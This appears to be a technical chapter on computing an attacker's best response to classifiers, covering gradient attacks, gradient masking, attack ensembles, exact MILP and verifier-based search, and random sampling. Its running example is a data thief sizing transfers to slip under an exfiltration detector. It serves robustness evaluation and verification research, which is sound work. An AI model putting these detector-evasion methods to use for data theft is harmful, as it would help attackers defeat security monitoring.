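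With one feature, the curvature is the change in slope divided by the distance. In the logistic example, the slope of u is 0.566 at 3 GB and −0.055 at 4 GB, so it falls by 0.621 per gigabyte. The model's peak is at 4 − 0.055/0.621 = 3.91 GB, close to the true 3.93. A plain gradient step from 4 GB with η = 0.25 would reach only 3.99.

This speeds up the climb, but the search is still local. It also helps little on the piecewise linear example, where the gradient is constant between bends, so there is no curvature to measure.

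### The Carlini–Wagner penalty

Attackers often face a constraint as well as an objective, for instance to change an image as little as possible subject to its receiving a chosen label t. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe an early attack that turned the constraint into a penalty and gave the result to L-BFGS-B. Their own attack keeps this form but uses a better penalty. It minimises

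‖x − x₀‖² + λg(x), with g(x) = max(max_{i≠t} Zᵢ(x) − Z_t(x), −κ).

Here Zᵢ(x) is the network's raw score for class i, before it converts scores to probabilities. The penalty falls as the score for class t rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once t's score is higher by κ. A larger κ therefore gives a more confident misclassification.

If the weight λ is too small, the search barely leaves the original image, and if it is too large, the first steps follow the steepest route to the target label and the final change is larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use the smallest λ that still produces the target label, and find it by bisection. Of the seven penalties they tried, the worst produced changes three times as large, on average, as the best. Penalties based on probabilities did badly in part because their gradients are tiny near the original image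 and grow enormously on the way to the target, so no single λ suits the whole path.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" keeps each pixel between 0 and 1 by substituting xᵢ = (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)/2 and searching over w, which has no bounds. This avoids projection, which can interfere with methods that carry momentum from one step to the next because it moves the point without updating the momentum.

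A data thief can use the same construction. With a detector that flags transfers of 4 GB or more, the thief maximises

x − λ·max(x − (4 − κ), 0).

If λ is 0.5, each gigabyte over the limit adds half a gigabyte to the objective, so the search runs to the largest transfer allowed and the detector catches it. If λ is 2, the maximum is 4 − κ. The margin κ is necessary because a transfer of exactly 4 GB sets off the alarm.

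### Random restarts

The simplest remedy for local maxima is to run the ascent from many random starting points and keep the best result. In the worked example, half of all starting points lead to the lower peak, so k independent runs all miss the higher one with probability (1/2)^k. With ten channels, a single run finds the highest peak with probability 2⁻¹⁰, so all k runs miss it with probability (1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^k.

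| Restarts k | All miss, one channel | All miss, ten channels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 99.3% |
| 100 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 90.7% |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 37.6% |
| 4,714 | effectively zero | 1.0% |

A search that misses the best peak can still find a utility close to the maximum. With ten channels, 100 restarts have a 99.6 per cent chance of finding a total utility of at least 52 out of 60.

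To estimate the attacker's best response while training their detector, Petrova and colleagues sample 256n points, where n is the number of features, improve each by hill climbing, and keep the best. In the ten-channel example, 2,560 uniformly random starts would still miss the global maximum about 8 per cent of the time.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much restarts matter for image classifiers. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much better maxima than PGD, though they accept that isolated higher ones may exist.

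Similar values across restarts don't show that the global maximum is close, though. Suppose the worked example had 100 channels. The final utilities would cluster around 400, with about 95 per cent between 360 and 440. The maximum would be 600, yet 100,000 restarts would have less than a 3 per cent chance of finding a result of 500 or more. Real networks may not behave like independent channels, but the histogram of final losses could look the same whether or not they do.

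Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, could check this directly because their digit classifier was small enough for an exact solver. On some images, gradient descent started in the wrong direction and ended in an inferior local minimum. Taking random steps before the descent didn't help much. Taking a small step towards the true optimum did, but that requires already knowing where the optimum is.

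### When the gradient misleads

A defence can stop gradient-based attacks without removing the inputs they search for, which is called *gradient masking*. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design necessarily causes, and they found it in seven defences from a single machine learning conference. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repaired the search in attacks on several published defences and re-ran the attacks. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

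| Defence | What misled the attack | Main repair | Robust accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturated outputs | Use raw scores | 95% → 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Very noisy gradients | Average over nearby points | 67% → 9% |
| Random image transformations | Random gradients | Average over samples | 32% → 0% |
| JPEG compression | A step with no useful derivative | Approximate the derivative | 74% → 1% |
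| Ensemble of diverse networks | Only 10 steps | 100 steps | 48% → 0% |

**Flat regions and saturated outputs.** A detector that computes c = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) from a score z has a slope proportional to c(1 − c), which is almost zero when the detector is nearly certain. At z = 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds c to exactly 1, so the computed gradient of u is zero. Maximising log u = log R − log(1 + e^z), computed directly from z, avoids this problem. For R(x) = x and z = x − 5, the slope of log u at x = 25 GB, where z = 20, is −0.96.

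Cross-entropy saturates in the same way when a network is confident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this by dividing all of a network's raw scores by a constant, which changed none of its decisions but made PGD much more successful. Their alternative loss divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling has no effect. But Pintor and colleagues found that, against a detector whose scores were all nearly equal, an attack using this loss left robust accuracy at 20 per cent, while the same attack with cross-entropy reduced it to 2 per cent.

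Flat regions also occur far from the training data, where training did not constrain the classifier's shape. Biggio and colleagues add a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate samples. This steers the search back to regions where the score is informative, but the attacker may have to make more changes to get the same score.

**Decision trees and other steps without useful gradients.** A decision tree gives the same output throughout each of its regions, so its slope there is zero, and the reward term in ∇u pushes the attacker towards higher reward regardless of detection. The attacker can instead train a smooth surrogate on the real detector's labels, attack the surrogate, and test the result on the real detector, where it can fail if the surrogate is a poor copy. The attacker can also search without gradients. When Petrova and colleagues compared their detector with an Isolation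 Forest, which is built from random trees, they used the best of 30,000 sampled points as the attack.

If only one component is the problem and its output resembles its input, a simpler fix is to run that component as normal when evaluating the classifier but replace its derivative with that of the identity function. This works for JPEG compression, for example, because it barely changes an image.

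**Noisy or randomised classifiers.** When the defender draws a classifier at random, the gradient of a single draw may point the wrong way. If the defender mixes a few known classifiers, the attacker can compute the exact gradient as a weighted average of their gradients. Otherwise, the attacker can average the gradients from m random draws, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Researchers call this *expectation over transformation*. The same averaging works when the detection probability depends on unpredictable user traffic, as in the Dropbox example.

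Averaging over random shifts of the input can smooth out noise in a deterministic classifier, but it replaces the attacker's real objective with a different one. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) distinguishes this from averaging over the defender's randomness, which gives the real objective. In the worked example, averaging u over all points within 1 GB moves the upper peak from 6 to 6.5 GB, where the true utility is 5.5. The attacker should therefore finish with a search on the original utility.

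If its steps are too small, an attack may make little progress within its iteration budget, and if they are too large, it jumps back and forth over a peak in the objective. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD starts with steps as wide as the allowed region and checks progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the objective, or the best value has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. With cross-entropy as the objective, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

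The worked example shows why large early steps can help. Without Auto-PGD's momentum term, a search from 1 GB first jumps between 8 and 0 GB, of which 8 GB is better. Steps of 4 GB find nothing better, and the first step of 2 GB lands on the global maximum at 6 GB. A search in small steps from the same start would have stopped at 2 GB. The success of the large steps depends on the right-hand end of the region being on the slope of the higher peak, so they are not guaranteed to find the global maximum in other cases.

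Pintor and colleagues also found that PGD in four widely used software libraries returned the last point visited, even when an earlier one had fooled the classifier. To test for a broken search, they suggest removing the limit on how far the attack may change the input. The classifier certainly gives some inputs another label, so if the attack still fails, the search is at fault. Attacks on all six robust image classifiers they took from recent work failed this test on at least some inputs. An attack that passes may still miss changes within the limit that a stronger attack would find.

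### Estimating gradients from function values

An attacker who can evaluate u but not its gradient can estimate each slope by a finite difference,

∂u/∂xᵢ ≈ (u(x + heᵢ) − u(x − heᵢ))/(2h),

where eᵢ changes only feature i and h is a small distance. This takes 2n evaluations per gradient, which is six for a detector with three features but 6,144 for a small colour image. If u has a jump, the estimate detects it only when x is within h of it.

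For images, trying random changes and keeping those that help usually takes less computation. Square Attack does this with square patches of pixels. It is also a useful check on gradient-based attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, marks an evaluation as suspect if Square Attack does better than the attacks that use gradients.

### Attack ensembles

Each attack misses some adversarial examples that others find, so evaluators now run several and keep the best result for each input. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack became the standard. It combines Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on their rescaled loss with nine target classes, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and 5,000 queries of Square Attack. They ran it on more than 50 models, and for all but two it found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models, the difference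 was more than 10 percentage points.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tests 102 attack implementations and scores each by how closely it matches the best result that any of them found, across all sizes of change. Only a few attacks, among them Auto-PGD, came consistently close. The quality of the code mattered as much as the choice of algorithm, since Auto-PGD scored 90.9 per cent in one software library and 26 per cent in another on the same images. Differences in the number of restarts or the choice of loss often explain such gaps.

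Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build ensembles of attacks that use a fixed number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. They repeatedly allocate queries where they make the most progress per query towards the best known results. They chose the ensembles using 17 classifiers and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per input, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 when the size of a change was measured by the sum of all pixel changes, on 12 when it was measured by straight-line distance, and on 10 when it was measured by the largest change to any pixel. Restarts remain important, taking up 9,300 of the 12,000 queries in the ensemble for the sum of pixel changes.

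Both scores measure how close an attack comes to the best result in a pool of attacks, because nobody knows the true optimum for networks of this size. If every attack in the pool stops at the same local maximum, they all score 100 per cent, even if the global maximum is much higher.

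## Exact search with a proof of optimality

An exact search returns an input and a proof that no other input gives the attacker higher utility. The proof consists of upper bounds on the utility. If a solver divides the feature space into regions and shows that the utility is at most 6 in every region, an input with utility 6 is a best response. Gradients alone cannot provide these bounds because each one describes the utility only near a single point, so exact methods use the classifier's full description.

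### Writing a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program

A *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP) has a linear objective and linear constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. Software for solving MILPs is decades old and very good, so it helps to put the attacker's problem in this form. In a ReLU network, the only obstacle is the function max(z, 0), which is not linear.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace it as follows. Suppose a unit receives z and outputs y = max(z, 0), and z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. The unit gets one binary variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and four linear constraints:

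y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ z − L(1 − a),  y ≤ U·a.

If a = 1, the first and third constraints force y = z. If a = 0, the second and fourth force y = 0. The maps between layers are already linear, so the constraints describe the whole network exactly.

The bounds L and U determine which units need a binary variable. If L is zero or more, the unit is always on and y = z. If U is zero or less, the unit is always off and y = 0. Either way, the unit is linear over the whole region, so it needs no binary variable.

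The cheapest way to bound z is interval arithmetic, which sets each incoming value to whichever end of its range makes z largest or smallest. This ignores the fact that all those values come from the same input. Take the earlier detector's score,

s(x) = ReLU(x − 2) − 2 ReLU(x − 4) + 2 ReLU(x − 6),

for transfers x from 0 to 8 GB. Its true range is 0 to 2, but interval arithmetic gives −8 to 10. A slower method lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and solves it once for each end of the range. This gives −2 to 5. Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first and solve linear programs only for units whose sign is still unknown. In their tests on a digit classifier, this cut the mean time per image from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds.

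### Branch and bound

MILP solvers use a method called *branch and bound*.

1. **Relax.** Let every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, and solve the resulting linear program.
2. **Bound.** The relaxed problem allows everything the original did and more, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true one. Running the classifier on the relaxed solution's input gives a real attack, whose utility is a lower bound.
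3. **Split.** Choose a unit whose binary variable came out as a fraction, and create two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off.
4. **Discard.** Drop any subproblem whose upper bound is no higher than the best attack found so far. Repeat until no subproblem is left.

The worked example is small enough to solve by hand. Written out, the attacker's utility u(x) = x − 2s(x) is

u(x) = x − 2 ReLU(x − 2) + 4 ReLU(x − 4) − 4 ReLU(x − 6).

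The first and third units have minus signs, so in the relaxed problem their outputs take the smallest values allowed, which are the true ones. The middle unit has a plus sign, so its output takes the largest value allowed. Its input x − 4 ranges from −4 to 4, and the relaxed constraints let its output rise to x/2, the straight line between the ends of its graph. At x = 6 the relaxed output is 3 instead of the true 2. The extra 1 is multiplied by 4, so the relaxed utility is 10 instead of the true 6.

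| Subproblem | Upper bound | Where | True utility there | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All transfers, 0–8 GB | 10 | 6 GB | 6 | Split on the middle unit |
| Middle unit off, x ≤ 4 | 2 | 2 GB | 2 | Discard, since 2 is less than 6 |
| Middle unit on, x ≥ 4 | 6 | 6 GB | 6 | Stop, since the bound is attained |

Solving three linear programs proves that 6 GB is a best response. With loose input bounds for the middle unit, such as L = −100 and U = 100, the first program would have been almost useless, because its relaxed maximum would have been 202 instead of 10. Tjeng and colleagues tested the effect of looser bounds by replacing L and U with −M and M, where M is the larger of |L| and |U|, as several earlier encodings had done. The mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

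The number of subproblems can also grow very quickly. Suppose the attacker again uses ten channels, each with its own copy of the detector. The first relaxation gives an upper bound of 100 and an attack worth 60, with 6 GB in every channel. Splitting one channel's middle unit lowers the bound only to 96 on one side and 92 on the other, so the solver can't discard either side. If it splits only on middle units, it has to solve 287 linear programs. The first finds the best attack, and the other 286 only prove that no attack is better. With 100 channels, the proof would take about 2 × 10²¹ linear programs. A solver could avoid this by handling each channel separately, but ordinary networks can rarely be divided this way.

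### When the attacker can go anywhere

In the example, the attacker can choose any transfer from 0 to 8 GB, and each of the three units can be on or off. Suppose instead that the attacker must stay within 1 GB of a 5 GB transfer. Between 4 and 6 GB, the first two units are always on and the third is always off, so no binary variables remain. The utility over this range is 3x − 12, and a single linear program finds its maximum.

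Most research on exact search concerns this second kind of problem, because the usual question is whether a small change to a given image can fool a classifier. The results below are for Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifiers, where the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Certified training* trains a network to minimise a provable upper bound on its worst-case loss.

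| Network | ReLU units | Units of unknown sign | Labels ruled out in advance | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| One hidden layer, certified training by another method | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The solver takes longest on the smallest network because its running time depends on how many units could be either on or off, and on how many labels it cannot rule out before it starts. Tjeng and colleagues also ran their solver on a network with 107,496 units, and it reached its time limit on only 0.31 per cent of images. Fewer than 2 per cent of that network's units could be either on or off.

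Widening the attacker's region removes this advantage. In one test, Tjeng and colleagues computed the input bounds over all possible images instead of only those within 0.1 of the original. The mean time rose from 3.52 to 57.96 seconds, and the average number of subproblems from about 2 to 650. An unrestricted search would be harder still, because the attacker in this test had to stay within 0.1 of the original image and only the bounds ignored this limit.

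A data thief's search is unrestricted in this sense because there is no original transfer to stay close to. Over the whole feature space, a unit with a fixed sign contributes either nothing or a linear term, so it is unnecessary. Most units in a compact detector will therefore have an unknown sign. If exact search is tractable for such detectors, it is because they are small and have few features.

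### Rewards and mixtures

An MILP's objective must be linear. The worked example meets this condition, but the data thief's usual utility, u(x) = (1 − c(x)) R(x), is a product of two quantities that both depend on x.

One remedy is to take logarithms, as before. With the logistic formula for the detection probability, log u = log R(x) − log(1 + e^z), where z is the network's score. Both terms are concave if the reward is linear in the features, so each lies on or below all its tangent lines. The solver can therefore replace each term with a variable and use linear constraints to keep it below several tangents. This slightly overestimates log u, so it still gives a valid upper bound, and adding tangents near the current solution tightens the bound.

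Alternatively, the attacker can divide the possible rewards into narrow ranges. For rewards between r and 1.01r, solving one MILP gives the lowest score, which determines the lowest detection probability, c_min. The best utility in that range is then between r(1 − c_min) and 1.01r(1 − c_min). Covering all rewards from 0.1 to 10 GB to within 1 per cent takes 463 MILPs.

Mixtures are harder because the same input goes to every classifier, so the MILP has to contain all of them at once. A mixture of 20 detectors with 50 units each can need 1,000 binary variables. If the detector's input also includes unpredictable user traffic, as in the earlier Dropbox example, each possible amount of user traffic needs its own copy of every network. With 100 possible amounts, the total rises to 100,000 binary variables. Taking logarithms no longer helps, because the logarithm of an average of escape probabilities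 is not concave in the scores.

If every classifier in the mixture answers yes or no, the product of the reward and the probability of escape can be made linear. Let bᵢ be 1 if the attack escapes classifier i and 0 otherwise. For rewards of at most 10 GB, the attacker maximises Σ pᵢwᵢ, where each wᵢ is at most R(x) and at most 10bᵢ. Each wᵢ then equals the reward if the attack escapes classifier i and zero otherwise. For the mixture of thresholds at 4 and 9 GB, the first relaxation gives an upper bound of 6.25, and splitting lowers it to the true value of 4.5.

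### Tree ensembles

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so a collection of trees divides the feature space into boxes, each with a single output. An exact search therefore has only finitely many boxes to consider. Three features with 100 thresholds each give 101³ boxes, or about a million, and a computer can check them all, but it cannot check every box when the features are the 784 pixels of an image.

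For larger models, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write the problem as an MILP. Each distinct threshold test gets a binary variable, and each leaf gets a continuous one. A single tree can reproduce the mixture of thresholds at 4 and 9 GB. It first tests whether x < 4 and, if not, whether x < 9. Its three leaves have detection probabilities of 0, ½ and 1. With p₁ and p₂ for the two tests and l₁, l₂ and l₃ for the leaves, the constraints are

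- p₁ ≤ p₂, because any x below 4 is also below 9;
- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = 1, so that the tree has one active leaf;
- l₁ = p₁, so that the first leaf is active exactly when x < 4;
- l₂ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₃, so that the second test chooses between the other two leaves.

Within each leaf, the attacker should send as much as possible, so the objective is 4l₁ + 4.5l₂. Its maximum is 4.5, at l₂ = 1, which means a transfer just under 9 GB. No input reaches this value exactly, because x must be less than 9. Kantchelian and colleagues handle such strict inequalities by moving 10⁻⁴ back from the threshold.

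Their own objective is the smallest change to a given input that flips its label. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that the same method can minimise any linear objective, and that no successful attack exists if the solver finds the constraints infeasible. Further linear constraints can rule out impossible inputs. In the earlier DNS case study, for example, a constraint could cap the total entropy of the queries at a fixed multiple of their total length, which would bring the maximum closer to what real traffic can achieve.

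Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. Their solver found the smallest change needed to fool ordinary models with up to 1,000 trees, and these models were easier to fool than any other type they tried. The comparison slightly favours two of the other types, a neural network and a kernel-based classifier, because the researchers attacked them with local search, which can only overestimate the smallest change.

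They also trained a boosted-tree model on more than 11 million attacks. It again had 1,000 trees, but with up to six tests on each path instead of four. The solver ran for a day on one image's problem without finishing. The model was much harder to fool by changing a few pixels, the attack used in training, but easier to fool by small changes spread over many pixels.

### Reluplex and other satisfiability-based solvers

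Some exact solvers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether any input has a utility of at least 7. An attacker can find the maximum utility with a series of such questions, choosing each threshold by bisection.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an influential solver of this kind. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that starts from values that violate some constraints and repairs the violations one at a time. Reluplex stores each unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the unit would compute from the input.

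For example, Reluplex can check whether a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between 0 and 1, can output at least 0.5. It starts with every variable at zero and proceeds as follows.

1. The output is too small, so raise it to 0.5.
2. The two units must now add up to 0.5, so set the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. That unit has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which a ReLU cannot have, so raise its input to 0.5.
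4. That input is x itself, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of zero.

Every constraint now holds, so the answer is yes, and Reluplex found it without splitting either unit into on and off cases. It splits a unit this way only after repairing it five times. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, Reluplex undoes the last three together.

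Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. In a preliminary comparison on eight simple problems, Reluplex solved each in at most 93 seconds, while a leading commercial MILP solver solved three and timed out after four hours on each of the other five. Proving a harder property for 41 of the networks took Reluplex about four and a half days of computation and 1.5 million splits, and it timed out on the other four networks. It also failed on a property that covered a large region of the input space.

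NeuralSAT, a more recent solver, records the reason for each contradiction as a new logical rule, so it does not try the same combination of on and off units again. Solvers for ordinary logic problems have long used this technique.

### Branch and bound on graphics processors

The fastest current solvers still use branch and bound, but they seldom solve a linear program for each subproblem. They replace each unit with straight lines that bound its output from above and below, and combine the lines layer by layer into one linear bound on the network's output. This takes only matrix arithmetic, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many subproblems at once.

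In the worked example, the middle unit's output is at most x/2, as before. The other two need lower bounds, and max(z, 0) ≥ αz holds for any α between 0 and 1. Hence

u(x) ≤ x − 2α₁(x − 2) + 2x − 4α₃(x − 6).

With α₁ = 1 and α₃ = 0, the right-hand side is x + 4, which is at most 12 on this range. With α₁ = 1 and α₃ = ¼, it equals 10 for every x, which matches the linear program's bound. Solvers find good values of α by gradient ascent. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so if the search stops too early, the bound is looser but still valid.

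α,β-CROWN, which works in this way, came first in the most recent annual competition for neural network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, each within a time limit. Vibecheck, a solver that its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, answered 3,108, and NeuralSAT answered 2,637. A sample of α,β-CROWN's results shows what is now within reach.

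| Question set | Inputs | Questions | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Safety of controllers over all their states | 2–6 | 12 | 12 |
| Lattice networks over a whole square | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Random 3SAT formulas written as networks | 2–100 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware classifiers | about 4,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
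| Image classifiers with certified training | 3,072 or more | 60 | 38 |

Three solvers answered all the ACAS Xu questions within about two minutes each, including the ones Reluplex failed to answer in 2017. The controllers and lattice networks are the closest to a data thief's problem, because they have few inputs and the questions cover the whole input region. With so few inputs, a solver can also cut the region into smaller boxes, in which more units have a fixed sign. These results suggest that exact search can handle a small ReLU detector with a handful of features, even when the attacker is unrestricted.

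Four solvers answered every query about the 3SAT networks, which resemble those that make the problem NP-complete. But random formulas of this size may be much easier than the hardest ones. Kaulen made the set of certified image classifiers hard by including a disproportionate number of queries that α,β-CROWN had failed to answer within 1,000 seconds each. These failures made up 5 per cent of a run of 60,000 queries about those classifiers.

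The competition's questions have yes-or-no answers, so an attacker who wants the exact maximum needs to ask a series of them. The standard question format also used to exclude multiplication and questions about more than one network. Researchers worked around this by adding the missing calculations to the network as extra layers. In one set of questions about power grids, these layers compute squares and sines, and α,β-CROWN still answered 68 of 69. A data thief could add the product of reward and escape probability in the same way. The 2026 format directly allows nonlinear operations and several networks, which a mixture of classifiers needs.

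### Stopping early and starting from an attack

A solver that runs out of time still gives a lower bound and a certified upper bound on the classifier's exploitability. The lower bound is the value of the best attack found so far, and the upper bound is the highest bound among the remaining subproblems. In the worked example, a solver stopped after the first linear program would return an attack worth 6 and a guarantee that no attack is worth more than 10.

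The range between the lower and upper bounds can be wide. For the network with one hidden layer in the earlier table, Tjeng and colleagues stopped the solver after 20 minutes per image, which left 16 per cent of images undecided, so they could show only that an attacker can cause between 14.4 and 30.8 per cent of test images to be misclassified. Setting most of the network's smallest weights to zero narrowed the range to between 15.0 and 18.3 per cent and raised the error on unaltered images by only 0.04 percentage points. A defender who wants a guarantee can therefore choose a classifier that is easier to analyse.

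A gradient attack can supply the lower bound before the solver starts, and a higher bound lets the solver discard more subproblems. Kantchelian and colleagues did this for their hardened trees, using a fast attack that changes one pixel at a time, and reported the best result after an hour. Carlini and colleagues used a Carlini–Wagner attack to get an upper limit on the smallest successful change to an image, then used Reluplex to narrow the remaining range by bisection until it was below 0.001. If Reluplex ran out of time, they kept the smallest successful change found so far.

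Even with this head start, their searches often did not finish, although the network had only 72 hidden units. When they measured distance by the largest change to any pixel, 38 of 90 searches finished. When they used the sum of all pixel changes, only 6 did, because each of the 784 pixels then added another ReLU to the problem.

A solver that starts from a good attack must still prove that no better one exists. In the ten-channel example, a solver that knew the best attack from the outset would still need to solve all 287 linear programs. The competition results show a similar gap between finding attacks and proving that none exists. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, ran projected gradient descent and then tried to compute a bound without splitting. It found 1,007 valid counterexamples, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. The contributors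 of some question sets had already removed cases that a gradient attack could solve, so attacks may do even better on ordinary networks.

### Rounding errors

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Exact fractions would avoid the problem, but Katz and colleagues estimate that they are at least ten times slower. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers instead, measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. This makes a false answer less likely but still possible.

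Another reason to compute tight bounds is that MILP solvers accept binary variables that are slightly off from 0 or 1, typically by up to about 10⁻⁵. If a unit has a loose upper bound of U = 1,000,000, a solver that treats a = 0.00001 as zero can let the unit output 10 when it should be off.

An error in the solver's upper bound is harder to detect than an error in the attack it returns. Anyone can check the attack by running the classifier on it once, but exposing a false bound may require finding an attack that the solver missed. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents an efficient way to find such attacks on networks that an exact verifier has declared safe. The same network can also give slightly different outputs on different hardware or software, so a proof about one implementation may not hold for another.

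Near a decision boundary, it can be unclear whether an attack works. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that broke the constraints by a tiny amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that one solver could therefore prove that no attack existed while another submitted one, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly and computed the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output missed its target by less than 10⁻⁴, the solver still received full points, but its answer did not count as evidence against another solver's proof.

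Bugs in the solvers' code are another risk. On a set of questions with deliberately hidden attacks, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. A defender can guard against small rounding errors by proving a slightly stronger statement, for example that every transfer above 4 GB scores at least 10⁻⁴ above the alarm threshold. Guarding against bugs requires a proof that a separate program can check, and the competition's organisers hope to eventually require one from every solver.

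## Grids, sampling and basin-hopping

The methods in this section fall between exact solvers and gradient-based attacks. They search the whole feature space but usually don't guarantee how close their answer is to optimal. Most need only values of the attacker's utility u, so they also work on decision trees and other classifiers without useful gradients.

Software libraries often call these methods "global optimisation", a term that is easy to misread. SciPy, a popular Python library for scientific computing, is typical. Its one-line description of *basinhopping* is "Find the global minimum of a function", but lower on the same page the developers explain that there is no way to tell whether a random search has found it. "Global" refers to where the method looks and, at best, also means that the method would approach the true optimum if it ran forever.

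That is a weak guarantee. In *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, Malherbe and Vayatis (2017) prove that a method approaches the maximum of every function with a finite limit on its slope if and only if its evaluation points eventually fill the whole space, which pure random sampling achieves. They also prove that if the attacker doesn't know the slope limit, the best value found after any fixed number of evaluations can be arbitrarily far below the maximum. By contrast, an exact search can stop at any time with an upper bound on the maximum, as can Lipschitz search, the last method in this section.

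### Uniform grids

A grid search picks k evenly spaced values for each feature, evaluates u at every combination and returns the best point. With n features this takes kⁿ evaluations. SciPy's *brute* function uses 20 values per feature by default, so it needs 8,000 evaluations for three features and about 10¹³ for ten. The result is reliable if there are few features and the utility changes little between neighbouring grid points.

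A grid search can run out of memory before it runs out of time. When the defender keeps changing a mixture of classifiers, it helps to store each classifier's output at every grid point, as Šilhavý does. The attacker can then compute the utility against any new mixture as a weighted sum of stored numbers, without running the old classifiers again. But with 100 values for each of five features, the grid has 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ points, and storing their coordinates at 4 bytes each takes about 200 gigabytes. The attacker can instead work out the coordinates from a point's position in the list, but the outputs still need 40 gigabytes per classifier at 4 bytes each.

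### Random sampling

Suppose the points that would satisfy the attacker fill a fraction p of the feature space. A uniformly random point misses them with probability 1 − p, so N independent points all miss with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For a 99 per cent chance of at least one hit, N must be at least log(0.01)/log(1 − p), which is about 4.6/p when p is small.

If the target is a box one tenth as wide as the space in every feature, it fills 0.1² = 0.01 of the space when there are two features and 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, when there are ten.

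| Features | Share of the space p | Samples for a 99% chance | Chance that 30,000 samples all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 459 | about 10⁻¹³¹ |
| 3 | 0.001 | 4,603 | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 5 | 0.00001 | about 460,000 | 74% |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | about 46 billion | 99.9997% |

A grid with ten values per feature always hits this box, using 100 points for two features and 10 billion for ten. Sampling does better when some features hardly matter. If only two of the ten features affect the utility, the box spans the full range of the other eight, so p is 0.01 again and 459 samples are enough. The grid still needs 10 billion points, because it tries each pair of values for the two important features 100 million times.

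With hill climbing from each sample, a sample only has to land on the slopes of the highest peak to lead to the maximum. In the worked example with peaks at 2 and 6 GB, transfers whose utility is within 0.1 of the maximum make up one sixtieth of the range, but half of all starting points lead to the maximum. With ten channels, a random sample has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ of coming within 1 of the maximum total, compared with 1 in 1,024 for a random start followed by hill climbing.

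The climbing takes time, though. When Petrova and colleagues trained their detector this way, the search for best responses already took more than 93 per cent of the running time with three features. For their DNS case study they skipped the climbing and took the best of 30,000 samples. They repeated this estimate 10,000 times, and the result was always between 58.37 and 58.75.

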